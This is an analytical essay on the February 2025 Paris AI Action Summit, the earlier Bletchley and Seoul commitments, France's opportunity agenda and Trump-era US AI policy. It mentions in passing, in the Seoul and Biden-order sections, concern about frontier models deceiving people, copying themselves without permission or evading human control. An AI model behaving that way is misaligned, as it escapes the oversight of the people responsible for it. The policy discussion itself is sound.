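# Could a safety-focused Paris summit have kept the United States in AI risk cooperation?

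## What happened at the Paris summit of February 2025, and what is disputed?

France and India chaired the AI Action Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence, at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series that the British government began in 2023 for states to discuss the dangers of the most advanced AI systems. France instead centred the Paris programme on investment, adoption and access and gave catastrophic risk a minor place, so the programme can fairly be called an "opportunity agenda". Fifty-eight states signed the closing text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (the Paris statement), but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

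The dispute is over how much France's agenda contributed to the American refusal. One side argues that the agenda gave a new US administration an excuse to leave the cooperation on AI risk it had inherited. The other side argues that the administration had already changed course, and that a summit about safety would also have failed.

### What governments had promised before Paris

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade, a British trade body, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to its text, the Bletchley Declaration. They included the United States and China, as Silicon UK reported in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.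 According to *Countries agree to safe AI development in Bletchley Declaration*, a summary by the British industry association ADS, they were concerned about people who deliberately misuse a model and about models that their makers fail to control. The declaration also covered AI's benefits, and its first sentence, in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), is about AI's "enormous global opportunities".

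Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced texts at two levels, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reprinted in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of the EU and ten countries, including the United States, signed a short Seoul Declaration. In an annex, they stated a shared ambition to build an international network around AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models.

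The next day, ministers of 27 countries and the EU signed a firmer statement. They agreed that a frontier model could pose "severe risks" if it could meaningfully help non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons. (Officials group these with radiological and nuclear weapons as CBRN.) They said the same of a model that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. China took part in person but is not among the signatories listed in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government press release that closed the summit.

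Two of the promises made in Seoul fell due in Paris, and together they are the "Seoul commitments".

At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, the French firm Mistral and the Chinese firm Zhipu, agreed to publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks by the time of the French summit, according to the text in ETO's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each framework would set out how the developer will measure its models' risks and at what point it would consider them intolerable. The companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below that point, according to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*. More firms joined later, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute put the total at 20.

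States made the second promise, which concerned risk thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which developers or states agree that safeguards are required. The UK government announced in a press release that countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", but ministers signed a weaker statement. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals" for consideration before Paris. A government could drop that plan without breaking a commitment. Still, the United States had endorsed the idea that some capabilities call for safeguards everywhere, along with a target date for proposals.

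### Two days in Paris

According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, Britain had capped its summit at 100 people from 30 countries, while France brought in more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, including several dozen heads of state. The analysis adds that the larger crowd made consensus much harder but suited France's wish to attract investors. The programme had five themes: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety was covered under "trust in AI", but it was no longer the central theme, as Tech Policy Press observed before the event in *From Safety to Action*.

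The announcements were mainly about money. France said it had secured more than €109 billion in investment commitments. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, presented a €200 billion plan for Europe, three quarters of it from a private coalition. Nine countries launched a platform for public-interest AI, and the signatories backed new observatories to study AI's effects on energy use and jobs. The Seoul commitments got little attention on the main stage. CSIS found that many companies had published their frameworks but that none presented one at the summit. The Paris statement contains no thresholds.

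Vice President JD Vance spoke for the United States on the second day. He warned against "excessive regulation" and left after his speech, according to Hallam's (2025) report for the German broadcaster DW, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. The US government gave no official reason for not signing, according to Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework*. A British spokesman made the opposite complaint to Vance's, saying that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security.

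The Council of the EU had already circulated a draft of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) to member states on 7 February, three days before the summit opened. The body of the signed version differs from that draft only in one sentence about existing governance efforts and in the number of countries attending, which the draft had left blank. A different Paris statement would therefore have required different preparations in the months when France was drafting and consulting.

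Accounts of the summit give 58, 60 or 61 signatories. The official list, in the French president's office's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), settles the number at 60. It lists them all under "signatory countries", but only 58 are states, including the Vatican. The other two are the European Union and the Commission of the African Union. All 27 EU members are among the 58, so the EU's own entry adds no country. The office of the Prime Minister of Canada published the same 60 names.

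The correct count is therefore 58 states, or 60 signatories with the two regional bodies. CSIS and the Algerian channel AL24 News both gave 61, which matches neither this list nor the other one in circulation. That other list, in the Élysée's English-language *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), probably caused some of the confusion. It has 73 lines, repeats Estonia, omits Cambodia, and ends with 15 organisations, including a Paris university and the AI company Hugging Face.

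| Text | Signatories | United States | China | Severe or catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 states and the EU | signed | signed | "catastrophic" harm |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 states and the EU | signed | did not sign | a "broad range of risks" only |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 states and the EU | signed | did not sign | "severe risks", with examples |
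| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | did not sign | signed | none |

Of the 27 states whose ministers signed in Seoul, 21 signed in Paris. The other six were the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. A state's absence from the list of signatories does not necessarily mean it refused to sign, and only the American and British absences from the list drew much notice.

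### The two arguments

Each side rests its case on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if some past event had been different.

The first argument, the *cover argument*, is that the opportunity agenda made the American exit easier or less politically damaging. The United States had already signed at Bletchley and twice at Seoul, and the work on thresholds was due in Paris. If France had proposed a short draft on biological weapons and loss of control, then to leave, the new administration would have had to publicly reject, beside its allies, something the US government had endorsed less than nine months before, and explain what was wrong with it.

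The text France proposed covered inclusivity, sustainability and multilateral governance, so an American official could reject it without mentioning catastrophic risk. Britain also declined to sign, and the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns on AI risk, had urged countries not to sign because it found the text so vague. President Emmanuel Macron was poorly placed to object to Vance's speech because he was himself calling for less red tape, although he added that some regulation was necessary for public trust. CSIS judged that the Trump administration "clearly agrees" with Macron's move away from rights and risks and towards opportunity.

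The causal claim is that France's agenda made it easier for the United States to leave AI risk cooperation, and that if leaving had been harder, the United States would have left later, less completely, or not at all. Those outcomes are very different. A reader can accept that the agenda made refusal easier and still doubt that it determined what the United States did.

The *prior-policy argument* holds that the United States would have refused to sign the Paris statement even if France had set a different agenda. Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the summit. The law firm Pinsent Masons called the precise American reasons unclear, but noted that he had immediately revoked his predecessor's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI, and that parts of the statement ran against his administration's direction. On this account, the election explains both the revocation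 and the refusal.

Shared thresholds would have required more of American companies than anything in the Paris statement did, and the United States, having refused to sign that soft text, was unlikely to sign a more demanding one. If that is right, a safety summit would have produced a sharper break than the one that occurred.

Both arguments depend on assumptions that their supporters usually leave unstated. The cover argument works only if American policy was still unsettled enough in early February for embarrassment to change it. The prior-policy argument requires that policy had already turned against every kind of cooperation on AI risk, including kinds that cost American companies nothing, and the revocation of a domestic order does not establish that. The two arguments are partly compatible, since the summit could have made it easier for the United States to leave even if it had already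 decided to.

The United States signed the New Delhi Declaration, the closing text of the fourth summit, in February 2026. A meeting in Paris on 9 November 2026 produced the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which is separate from the 2025 Paris statement. These events cannot show how a different summit in February 2025 would have gone, but they are some evidence on whether American refusals depended on the content of the text.

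### What would count as staying?

"Kept in cooperation" can mean at least four things, and much of the disagreement comes from people using it in different senses.

1. **Signing a leaders' text that names catastrophic risk.** The Bletchley Declaration is the model. The leaders' declaration at Seoul would already fall short, because the passages on severe risks were in the ministers' statement.
2. **Joint technical testing between government institutes.** In the annex to the Seoul Declaration, leaders listed what this could involve: sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, and exchanging or jointly building evaluations. The institute network began work in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US one became the Center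 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. A new name says little about whether the testing goes on.
3. **Accepting shared thresholds or duties.** This is what the ministers at Seoul hoped to have proposals for. It is the most demanding of the four, since a threshold with any force could oblige a company to hold back a product.
4. **Government talks on incidents and shared dangers.** The Seoul annex mentions the monitoring of safety incidents as a possible joint step. Two governments can also hold such talks alone, rivals included, with no common declaration.

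A summit host has much more influence over some forms of AI risk cooperation than others. It drafts the closing text, so it largely controls whether leaders get the chance to name catastrophic risk. Agreeing on risk thresholds takes months of technical work and the consent of the countries where the developers are based. Joint testing is run by government agencies, whose staff can continue it whatever their presidents sign or refuse to sign. An actual incident may do more than any summit to bring about talks on incidents. So joint testing could have collapsed even if the United States had signed in Paris, and the US refusal to sign could have left testing unaffected.

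The refusal is hard to use as evidence even on the first meaning, because the Paris statement did not name catastrophic risk. The United States could have signed it and still not have cooperated in that sense.

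## When and why did France put opportunity ahead of safety?

The Paris statement omits catastrophic risk largely because of choices France had made by July 2024, more than three months before Donald Trump won the US election on 5 November. The thinking behind those choices was older, and much of it concerned the French economy.

### From a national commission to an "Action" summit

In March 2024 the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, a group of experts, advised President Macron on national AI policy. Anne Bouverot, an engineer with a doctorate in AI, co-chaired the commission, and Macron chose her as his special envoy to prepare the summit. The first chapter of the commission's report, *AI* (2024), is titled "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it". In the summary, the experts rejected "horror scenarios" and wrote that today's AI systems would not bring about the end of humanity.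 This claim doesn't cover later and more capable systems, which are what people who worry about extinction mostly worry about. The experts took other dangers seriously, including cyber attacks, disinformation, and control of the technology by a few companies or countries.

The catastrophe they feared was economic. They estimated that the United States invested 20 times as much in AI as France, or three to four times as much after adjusting for wealth, and that AI could add €250 billion to €420 billion to French GDP after ten years. They cited imperial China as a warning to countries that sit out a technological revolution. Its income per head was close to European levels in the mid-17th century but about a tenth of them by 1900. They asked for €5 billion of public money a year for five years so that France could avoid a milder version of that decline.

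The commission also proposed a World AI Organization with the power to set binding standards for AI systems, and an international fund, with €500 million a year, for "public interest AI", meaning free and open services, independent research and similar projects. The World AI Organization was not created, but something like the fund was. At the summit, France and its partners launched Current AI, a foundation to help lower-income countries use the technology, with about $400 million to start, according to Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*.

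On 21 May 2024, Macron joined the Seoul summit by video and received technology leaders at the Élysée. *Macron announces new investments in tech* (Davies, 2024) quoted his promise that the "city of lights" would become the city of artificial intelligence. According to the French government's press release the next day, *France 2030* (2024), he reaffirmed AI as a strategic priority with nearly €2.5 billion behind it. France must already have agreed to host the next summit, because companies in Seoul were promising to publish their frameworks in time for it, although Tech Policy Press dated the announcement to just after Seoul. The same month, France issued a joint declaration with China that dealt with AI safety and existential risk, so French diplomats had not given up the subject altogether.

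The summit had its new name by 19 July, when Bouverot was in Washington to meet US officials. That day the podcast host Tammy Haddad of the Washington AI Network (2024) asked her about the change from "Safety" to "Action". Bouverot said that a focus on safety tends to dwell on risks and so keeps people from "being on the front foot", and that after two summits the public should see that governments were "not just meeting to meet". Only the first is a reason to move away from safety, since a safety summit could also have taken action by agreeing on risk thresholds. A week later, Axios reported her call for action in *It's time for "concrete action," says Macron's AI expert* (2024).

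### The five workstreams

Five working groups began meeting that summer, each under an envoy. The French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* describes what each was preparing.

| Workstream | Envoy | Planned work |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest AI | Martin Tisné | A global platform for shared data, open models and independent tools |
| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | A network of observatories on jobs, and talks between employers and unions |
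| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | Faster adoption, intellectual property, more sustainable AI |
| Trusted AI | Guillaume Poupard | Open technical tools, common standards, a review of companies' existing commitments |
| Global governance | Henri Verdier | Coordination of existing initiatives, with India co-chairing the group |

More than 700 people took part in these groups, and a steering committee of some 40 countries and institutions met five times. The structure included safety work under Poupard, but safety was a small part of the summit's aims. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists three objectives, and safety appears only as the word "safe" in the first: giving many people access to "independent, safe and reliable AI", making AI greener, and making global governance effective and inclusive.

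In the July interview, before the American election, Bouverot described a two-day format, with a day for companies, researchers and civil society before the leaders met. She named public interest AI as the main result she wanted and the future of work as another major topic. She also said that France did not want "any further voluntary commitments" from companies. That decision mattered more than the summit's name, because voluntary commitments were the main thing the first two summits had obtained from developers.

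The Paris statement was still in draft in February 2025, and the investment total became public only on the eve of the summit, but France's direction did not change after November. On 29 November, three weeks after Trump's victory, the French government's *AI Action Summit* (2024) announced a series of "AI Convergence" challenges to show off French research and industry, as one would have expected from Bouverot's remarks in July.

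### What France wanted from the summit

The industrial motive is the oldest and best documented. In July Bouverot praised Choose France, the yearly event at Versailles where the government tries to attract foreign companies, and said other countries were asking whether the summit would offer something similar. Parts of the press kit read like an investment prospectus. The government advertises cheap nuclear electricity, supply contracts of five to fifteen years and a bill to speed up permits for data centres before it sets out the summit's aims.

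The result was €109 billion in investment pledges. They came from both French and foreign investors, according to *AI Summit*, an article on the website of the French cloud company Cloud Temple. Wildeford, an American forecaster who was otherwise critical of the summit, called it a successful fundraising campaign but noted that nobody had specified over how many years the money would arrive. The pledges made in February do not prove what France intended the previous summer, and the Choose France remark is better evidence of that.

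France also had companies to protect, above all Mistral, the Paris developer that French officials present as Europe's answer to OpenAI. During the negotiations on the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy tried to loosen the rules, and Tech Policy Press reported the argument that the law could be "lethal" for Mistral and firms like it. France voted for the act after winning amendments. Having just fought for looser rules, the French government would have found it awkward to inherit thresholds meant to identify models that a company should hold back.

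France also wanted to bring in more countries, a wish that seems to have been sincere as well as useful. Officials counted only seven countries, including France, that took part in all the main international AI initiatives, and 119 that took part in none. Bouverot said the conversation should not be reserved for "the happy few". Governments in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia had asked her for computing power, data and training, and had not asked about loss of control over frontier models.

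Doubts about extreme risk made this easier. In the press kit Bouverot wrote of a shift "from science fiction to reality", and shortly before the summit she told an interviewer that there was currently no evidence that AI systems could escape human control. Her view of where danger comes from may have mattered even more than her view of how much there is. In July she argued that losing access to a chatbot is merely annoying, and that special procedures are needed when an airline or another industry builds a model into its operations. On that view risk depends on how people use a model, whereas the thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul rest on the idea that a model's capabilities can make it dangerous whoever uses it.

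The Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable open model in January 2025, six months too late to explain the summit's name, its workstreams or the decision against new commitments, although the release is sometimes listed among France's motives. The news unsettled American technology firms just before the summit, and it may well have made the mood in Paris more optimistic. Tech Policy Press suggested it might strengthen Mistral's case for frugal, open models.

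### What became of the Seoul promises

Seoul had left the Paris hosts two pieces of unfinished business, the shared thresholds and the companies' safety frameworks.

France stopped mentioning the thresholds without any announcement. When Haddad asked in July what would happen to technical testing, Bouverot said the work should continue and mentioned the network of safety institutes, but not thresholds. The government also left them out of the press kit's page on trusted AI, where they would have belonged. France offered standards instead. When asked how voluntary promises could become rules, Bouverot said experts should set standards and developers should publish how well they meet them. This is a serious answer, but it covers only half of the problem. A company can use a testing standard to measure a dangerous capability, but somebody still has to decide how much of that capability is too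 much, which was the question left over from Seoul.

The companies did better than the governments. Wildeford welcomed new frameworks from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, and found that every leading company investing billions in AI now had some commitment in place. The notable exception was Mistral, a French company that had signed up in Seoul but had published nothing by the time the summit opened. There is no evidence that this failure was connected to the French agenda, but it would have embarrassed France if the summit had been meant to examine the frameworks one by one.

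In July Bouverot said the summit should "take stock" of existing commitments, and the French government repeated the phrase in the press kit but named no reviewer or criteria. No company presented its framework in Paris, so the review cannot have amounted to much. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo written shortly before the summit with input from organisers of the earlier ones, argued that the regular rhythm of the meetings turned discussion into firm commitments. The publication of the frameworks partly supports this, since the deadline set in Seoul prompted most companies to publish even though the hosts in Paris did little with it. But France set no new deadline for companies to improve what Wildeford considered mostly vague documents.

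The International AI Safety Report was treated similarly. Governments had commissioned it at Bletchley, and more than 30 countries, including France, supported the work. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired the group of about 100 experts who wrote it. Its 298 pages review the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and how it might cause harm, for instance by helping with hacking or biological attacks, or by evading human control. It was finished in time for Paris and could have been the scientific basis for a discussion of thresholds.

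Instead the organisers gave the report a side event. Wildeford wrote that the summit then "ignored it completely", which is probably too strong, because people in Paris did discuss it. According to a summary of the summit on the website of AI for Good, a United Nations platform, a former Chinese ambassador to London joked that the report was too long to read. The same summary describes the report as "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that looked to "tools not rules". French officials fitted the report into their own plan, in which Bletchley had begun building a scientific consensus and Paris would move on to technical solutions and standards. But the report described many open questions, including how fast capabilities would advance and whether the available safeguards would hold.

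### France's defence of its agenda

French officials did not accept that they had abandoned safety. In his preface to the press kit, Macron listed trusted AI among the summit's priorities and presented it as a continuation of Bletchley and Seoul. The government called safety and security "central to trust", and called trust a precondition for everything else it wanted. It promised work on serious risks from malicious use but did not mention loss of control. The trusted AI group brought together more than 20 states, about 50 civil society organisations and about 30 companies. During the summit, the organisers ran a crisis exercise for 250 to 300 AI developers and security experts. A week before the summit, France had announced INESIA, its institute for evaluating AI, although Wildeford described it as mainly a joint programme of existing bodies with no new resources.

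The best argument for the French approach is that it gives AI rules more legitimacy. If a few rich countries agree among themselves on how to control AI, other governments have little reason to comply, and they are more likely to take part if they get something from the technology. Bouverot made a similar point about ordinary citizens. She said a summit about frontier models and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) means little to most people, but they can see the value of detecting cancers. She also had a point about voluntary commitments. When Haddad remarked that "voluntary" basically means no one is checking, Bouverot agreed and said this was why they should move towards standards and published test results.

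None of this explains why a wider summit had to drop the thresholds. Velasco and colleagues distinguished three possible scopes for the series: the governance of advanced AI alone, advanced AI and its opportunities, and advanced AI and a range of other topics. They saw a precedent for the second in Seoul and placed Paris in the third. They worried that the third replaces a small group of developers with a much larger group of technology companies and draws the talks into broader disputes about digital regulation. They suggested two parallel tracks, with a core group working on advanced AI and a larger group on its benefits. France already had something close to this on paper in Poupard's workstream, but it would have had to give that workstream the job that ministers had set in Seoul.

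### Was Washington a reason?

This explanation would change if the organisers had softened their language on safety to keep Washington on board. Neither Bouverot's interview nor the official summit documents contain evidence that they did, but officials rarely publish such a motive. Earlier drafts of the Paris statement, or testimony from someone who negotiated it, would be needed to settle the question.

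The circumstantial evidence mostly suggests that France was not trying to please the incoming Trump administration. In the press kit, the government complained about the concentration of the AI market in a few private hands, called the industry's energy use unsustainable and promised to help carry out the UN's Global Digital Compact. A host seeking the administration's approval would have had good reason to cut those passages first.

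France's retreat from the proposed World AI Organization and Macron's speech at the summit do look a little like accommodation. The commission wanted binding standards in March 2024, but by February 2025 the government was writing that a single governance initiative "is not the answer". Officials gave no reason for the retreat, which may have begun by July, when Bouverot did not mention the organisation even though Haddad asked her about global rules. According to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), Macron said in his speech that Europe would simplify its regulation and "resynchronize with the rest of the world". He could well have had the new administration in mind, but the programme was months old by then, and he was talking about European law, where France had been resisting strict rules since before Trump's return.

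France had settled on the summit's name, emphasised public interest AI and decided against new commitments while Joe Biden was president and his government was building up its safety institute. These choices therefore cannot have been a response to Washington losing interest in AI risk, as the most ambitious form of the prior-policy argument would claim. France might have been hedging against a Trump victory, and Bouverot did remark in July that nobody knew how the election would go. But the programme follows so closely from what her commission had written in March that hedging is not needed to explain it.

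A more plausible explanation is that the same worry, that rules would hold back domestic companies, could have pushed both governments in the same direction without either following the other. That worry was present in Paris and in American politics before Trump took office. Critics had called the Bletchley summit alarmist before it opened. In September 2024 California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required safeguards from the largest AI developers, arguing that it could stifle innovation.

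This doesn't undermine the main prior-policy argument, which requires only that the new administration had made up its mind by February, whatever the reason for France's choices. It slightly strengthens the cover argument, because there was an agenda the Americans could have used as cover, though this doesn't show whether they did. France also had three months after the election to bring the thresholds back while the closing text was still open. There is no sign that it tried in either the government's November announcement or the programme that the Foreign Ministry published on 22 January, two days after Trump's inauguration.

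## What had Washington decided before the summit opened?

By 10 February 2025, Donald Trump had scrapped the Biden administration's central AI policy but had not yet replaced it. He had opposed Biden's approach to regulating AI companies for more than a year. It was much less clear whether his government would keep studying the dangers of advanced AI, alone or with allies.

### What Biden's government had built

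Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It covered workers, privacy and civil rights as well as safety. The key passage on extreme risk in the order's official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, for instance by making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, by automating powerful cyber attacks, or by deceiving people to escape their control. Ministers in Seoul named similar weapons and control risks almost seven months later, so the United States was endorsing ideas it had already adopted in its own policy.

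Companies building such a model had to tell the government about its training, how they protected it from theft, and what happened when testers tried to make it misbehave. Until the Commerce Department set better criteria, this requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Companies did not need a licence to release a model. Biden also instructed the State Department to lead efforts towards an international framework for managing AI's risks, partly by encouraging allies to support voluntary commitments like those American companies had made.

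The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute the same week, while Vice President Kamala Harris was at Bletchley. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the institute would evaluate the most advanced models and coordinate its work with similar bodies in allied countries, including Britain's. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has long written technical standards. Under its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued that October, made the institute the government's main point of contact for companies that volunteered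 their models for testing. The tests were to cover cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models acting autonomously, while the Energy Department handled nuclear risks.

The institute network followed on 21 November 2024, when officials from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco. The United States became its first chair, and the founding members included France but not China. In their mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) agreed to work together on research, testing, guidance on interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development.

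Their first joint test was modest. American, British and Singaporean experts led the exercise, which checked Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, for general academic knowledge, ability in several languages and tendency to make things up. They did not test whether it could help someone build a weapon. The exercise was mainly about method, and the U.S. Department of Commerce reported that small differences in how testers worked could affect the results. The members planned broader testing before the Paris summit. They also agreed on six qualities of a good risk assessment, such as transparency and reproducibility, but they were still far from agreeing on how much risk is too much.

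Trump had won the election 16 days earlier, and American officials may have had him in mind when they said the network would help avoid a patchwork of global rules "that could hamper innovation". They also announced a taskforce, led by the institute, in which the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other bodies would test models for national security risks. Its stated aims included keeping the American lead in AI and stopping adversaries from misusing American technology. A Republican administration could have taken over both projects without changing much of their language.

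### From the campaign to the first executive orders

Trump promised to cancel Biden's AI order long before anyone outside France knew what the Paris summit would look like. The Washington Times (2024) quoted his pledge at a December rally in Iowa to revoke it "on Day One" and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech. The Republican Party (2024) put the repeal into its platform the following July, saying the order "hinders AI Innovation" and imposes "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The party promised instead to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing."

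The first complaint is about regulation, and the second seems to be about the order's sections on equity and civil rights. Neither is about biological weapons or loss of control, and the AI paragraph doesn't mention the safety institute or the international summits. AI was not yet a top concern for voters, as Fortune (2024) noted that month, so the party had little need to say more. The omission is only weak evidence that Republicans approved of the safety work, but it does show that voters were never asked to choose between keeping it and ending it.

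Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The order is the 59th of the 78 items listed, between one on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. In the introduction Trump justified the revocations by attacking diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", and gave no reason specific to AI.

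Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI is the best documentary evidence that Washington had set its policy before the summit. It ended the reporting duty, which was the nearest thing the United States had to a risk threshold with legal force. It also cancelled the State Department's instruction to lead on an international framework, three weeks before a summit at which American diplomats might have been expected to follow it. Trump could have kept the sections on weapons and dropped the ones on equity, but he revoked the whole order. Because the order was one of 78 items on a list of revocations, it is hard to infer that anyone in the White House had considered the weapons sections and rejected them. More likely, nobody there thought them important enough to save.

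Three days later Trump signed a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump told three officials, including his national security adviser, to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, or propose doing so. The same three officials had to submit an AI action plan within 180 days, by 22 July.

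The order's title suggests that Trump already knew what the barriers were, but he did not name them (Fortune, 2025). The order doesn't mention the safety institute, the network of safety institutes, or the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul.

The word "dominance" is a bad sign for shared thresholds, because a government that wants its companies to dominate has an obvious reason to resist limits on them, particularly limits negotiated with competitors. The goal of dominance is a less serious obstacle to testing. Biden had also said that the United States must lead the world in AI and keep its technological edge, and he had treated testing as a way to keep that lead. The larger change is that Biden named international governance of AI as one of three objectives in his memorandum, while Trump's order does not mention it.

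### Who was going to Paris

Washington's plans came out piecemeal in the week before the summit. Rojas (2025), in *U.S. Vice President JD Vance to attend French AI summit*, reported on 4 February that Vance would attend. Kelly left the safety institute the next day, and nobody had announced a successor when Reuters published the most revealing report on 7 February.

According to Reuters' *Trump’s Paris AI summit delegation won’t include AI Safety Institute staff*, the administration had scrapped plans to send officials from the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department, including AI Safety Institute staff. Vance would instead travel with members of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, including Lynne Parker, its principal deputy director, and Sriram Krishnan, its senior adviser on AI. A spokesperson for the office confirmed those two names. The report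 of the cancellations relies on three anonymous sources, two close to Washington's plans and one briefed on the matter.

The people who gave Reuters the story said the staff were probably missing because the Commerce Department was still in transition after the inauguration, and they cautioned against taking the absence as proof that Washington had abandoned AI safety. Their explanation is plausible, since the Senate did not confirm a commerce secretary until 18 February. But it does not explain why Homeland Security officials also stayed home, and sources close to the administration may have wanted to make the decision sound less pointed than it was. Reuters's sources also expected the institute network to have a presence in Paris and said that American delegates could take part in its discussions, which would have been odd to allow if the White House had decided to end the cooperation.

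Whatever the reason for it, the choice meant that the officials who had run the joint tests and knew the network's plans for Paris would not be there. White House advisers could sit in on the discussions, but they would struggle to negotiate a technical text on dangerous capabilities at short notice. France's programme may have made the choice easier, because a delegation to an investment summit has less need for people who test models.

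Sending the vice president shows that the administration did not mean to ignore the summit, but it is weak evidence of what he would agree to. He had other business in Europe that week, including a meeting with the Ukrainian president in Munich, according to press pool reports published by The American Presidency Project (2025).

### The other exits

On 20 January, the day he revoked Biden's AI order, Trump also ordered the United States to withdraw from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. His list of 78 revocations included Biden's orders on American leadership in global health and on tackling the climate crisis. Trump left because he objected to the arrangements themselves, and he was willing to say so. No summit host had recently given him an excuse by reframing global health or climate change.

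This is a problem for the cover argument, which holds only if a government that openly left two of the world's best-known international arrangements would have been embarrassed to refuse a statement on AI, a subject with a much smaller public following. There is also evidence that the new administration was working from plans made well in advance, which French drafting could hardly have affected. A *Time* analysis made four days into the presidency, cited in the article *List of executive orders in the second Trump presidency*, found that nearly two-thirds of Trump's executive actions at least partly matched proposals in Project 2025, a conservative programme for government published before the election.

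But the comparison is imperfect. Trump had tried to leave both arrangements in his first term, and Biden had reversed him each time, so in January 2025 Trump was finishing what he had started. He had no such history with international work on AI. His first administration endorsed the OECD's principles on AI in 2019 and joined the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada had proposed, in 2020. The United States was also a major funder of the World Health Organization, and the climate agreement involved national targets for cutting emissions, whereas the institute network required neither large dues nor binding targets and was chaired by an American agency. The January exits show that Trump did not need political cover to leave something he disliked, but they are weaker evidence of whether he disliked this kind of cooperation or had even considered it.

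### What was still open

Several decisions that would have settled the matter were still months or weeks away when the delegation left for Paris.

| Policy or body | Position on 9 February 2025 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' duty to report on powerful models | Revoked on 20 January | None planned |
| State Department's instruction to lead on an international framework | Revoked on 20 January | None planned |
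| Biden's national security memorandum on AI | Still in force, under review | Recommendations due by 6 March |
| US AI Safety Institute | Still open, without a director | No date set |
| Institute network | United States still in the chair | Presence expected in Paris |
| AI action plan | Not yet written | Due by 22 July |

Trump did not revoke Biden's national security memorandum on AI, and ordered only a general review of Biden's national security memoranda. On paper, the United States was therefore still committed to "advance international AI governance" with its allies when the summit opened, even though three weeks earlier Trump had cancelled the order that the memorandum was written to carry out. Foreign governments would have been unwise to rely on this commitment, but its survival suggests that the new administration had not yet dealt with the national security side of AI policy,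 although it had dealt with the regulatory side on its first day.

The institute's survival supports the same conclusion. Revoking Biden's order did not abolish the institute, as Meyer (2025) explained in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*. After the summit, on 19 February, news outlets reported planned cuts at NIST, and Meyer concluded that the institute was "effectively done for". But the administration kept it and renamed it that June. Meyer's mistake was reasonable, and it shows how little an informed observer could tell about the policy even ten days after the summit opened.

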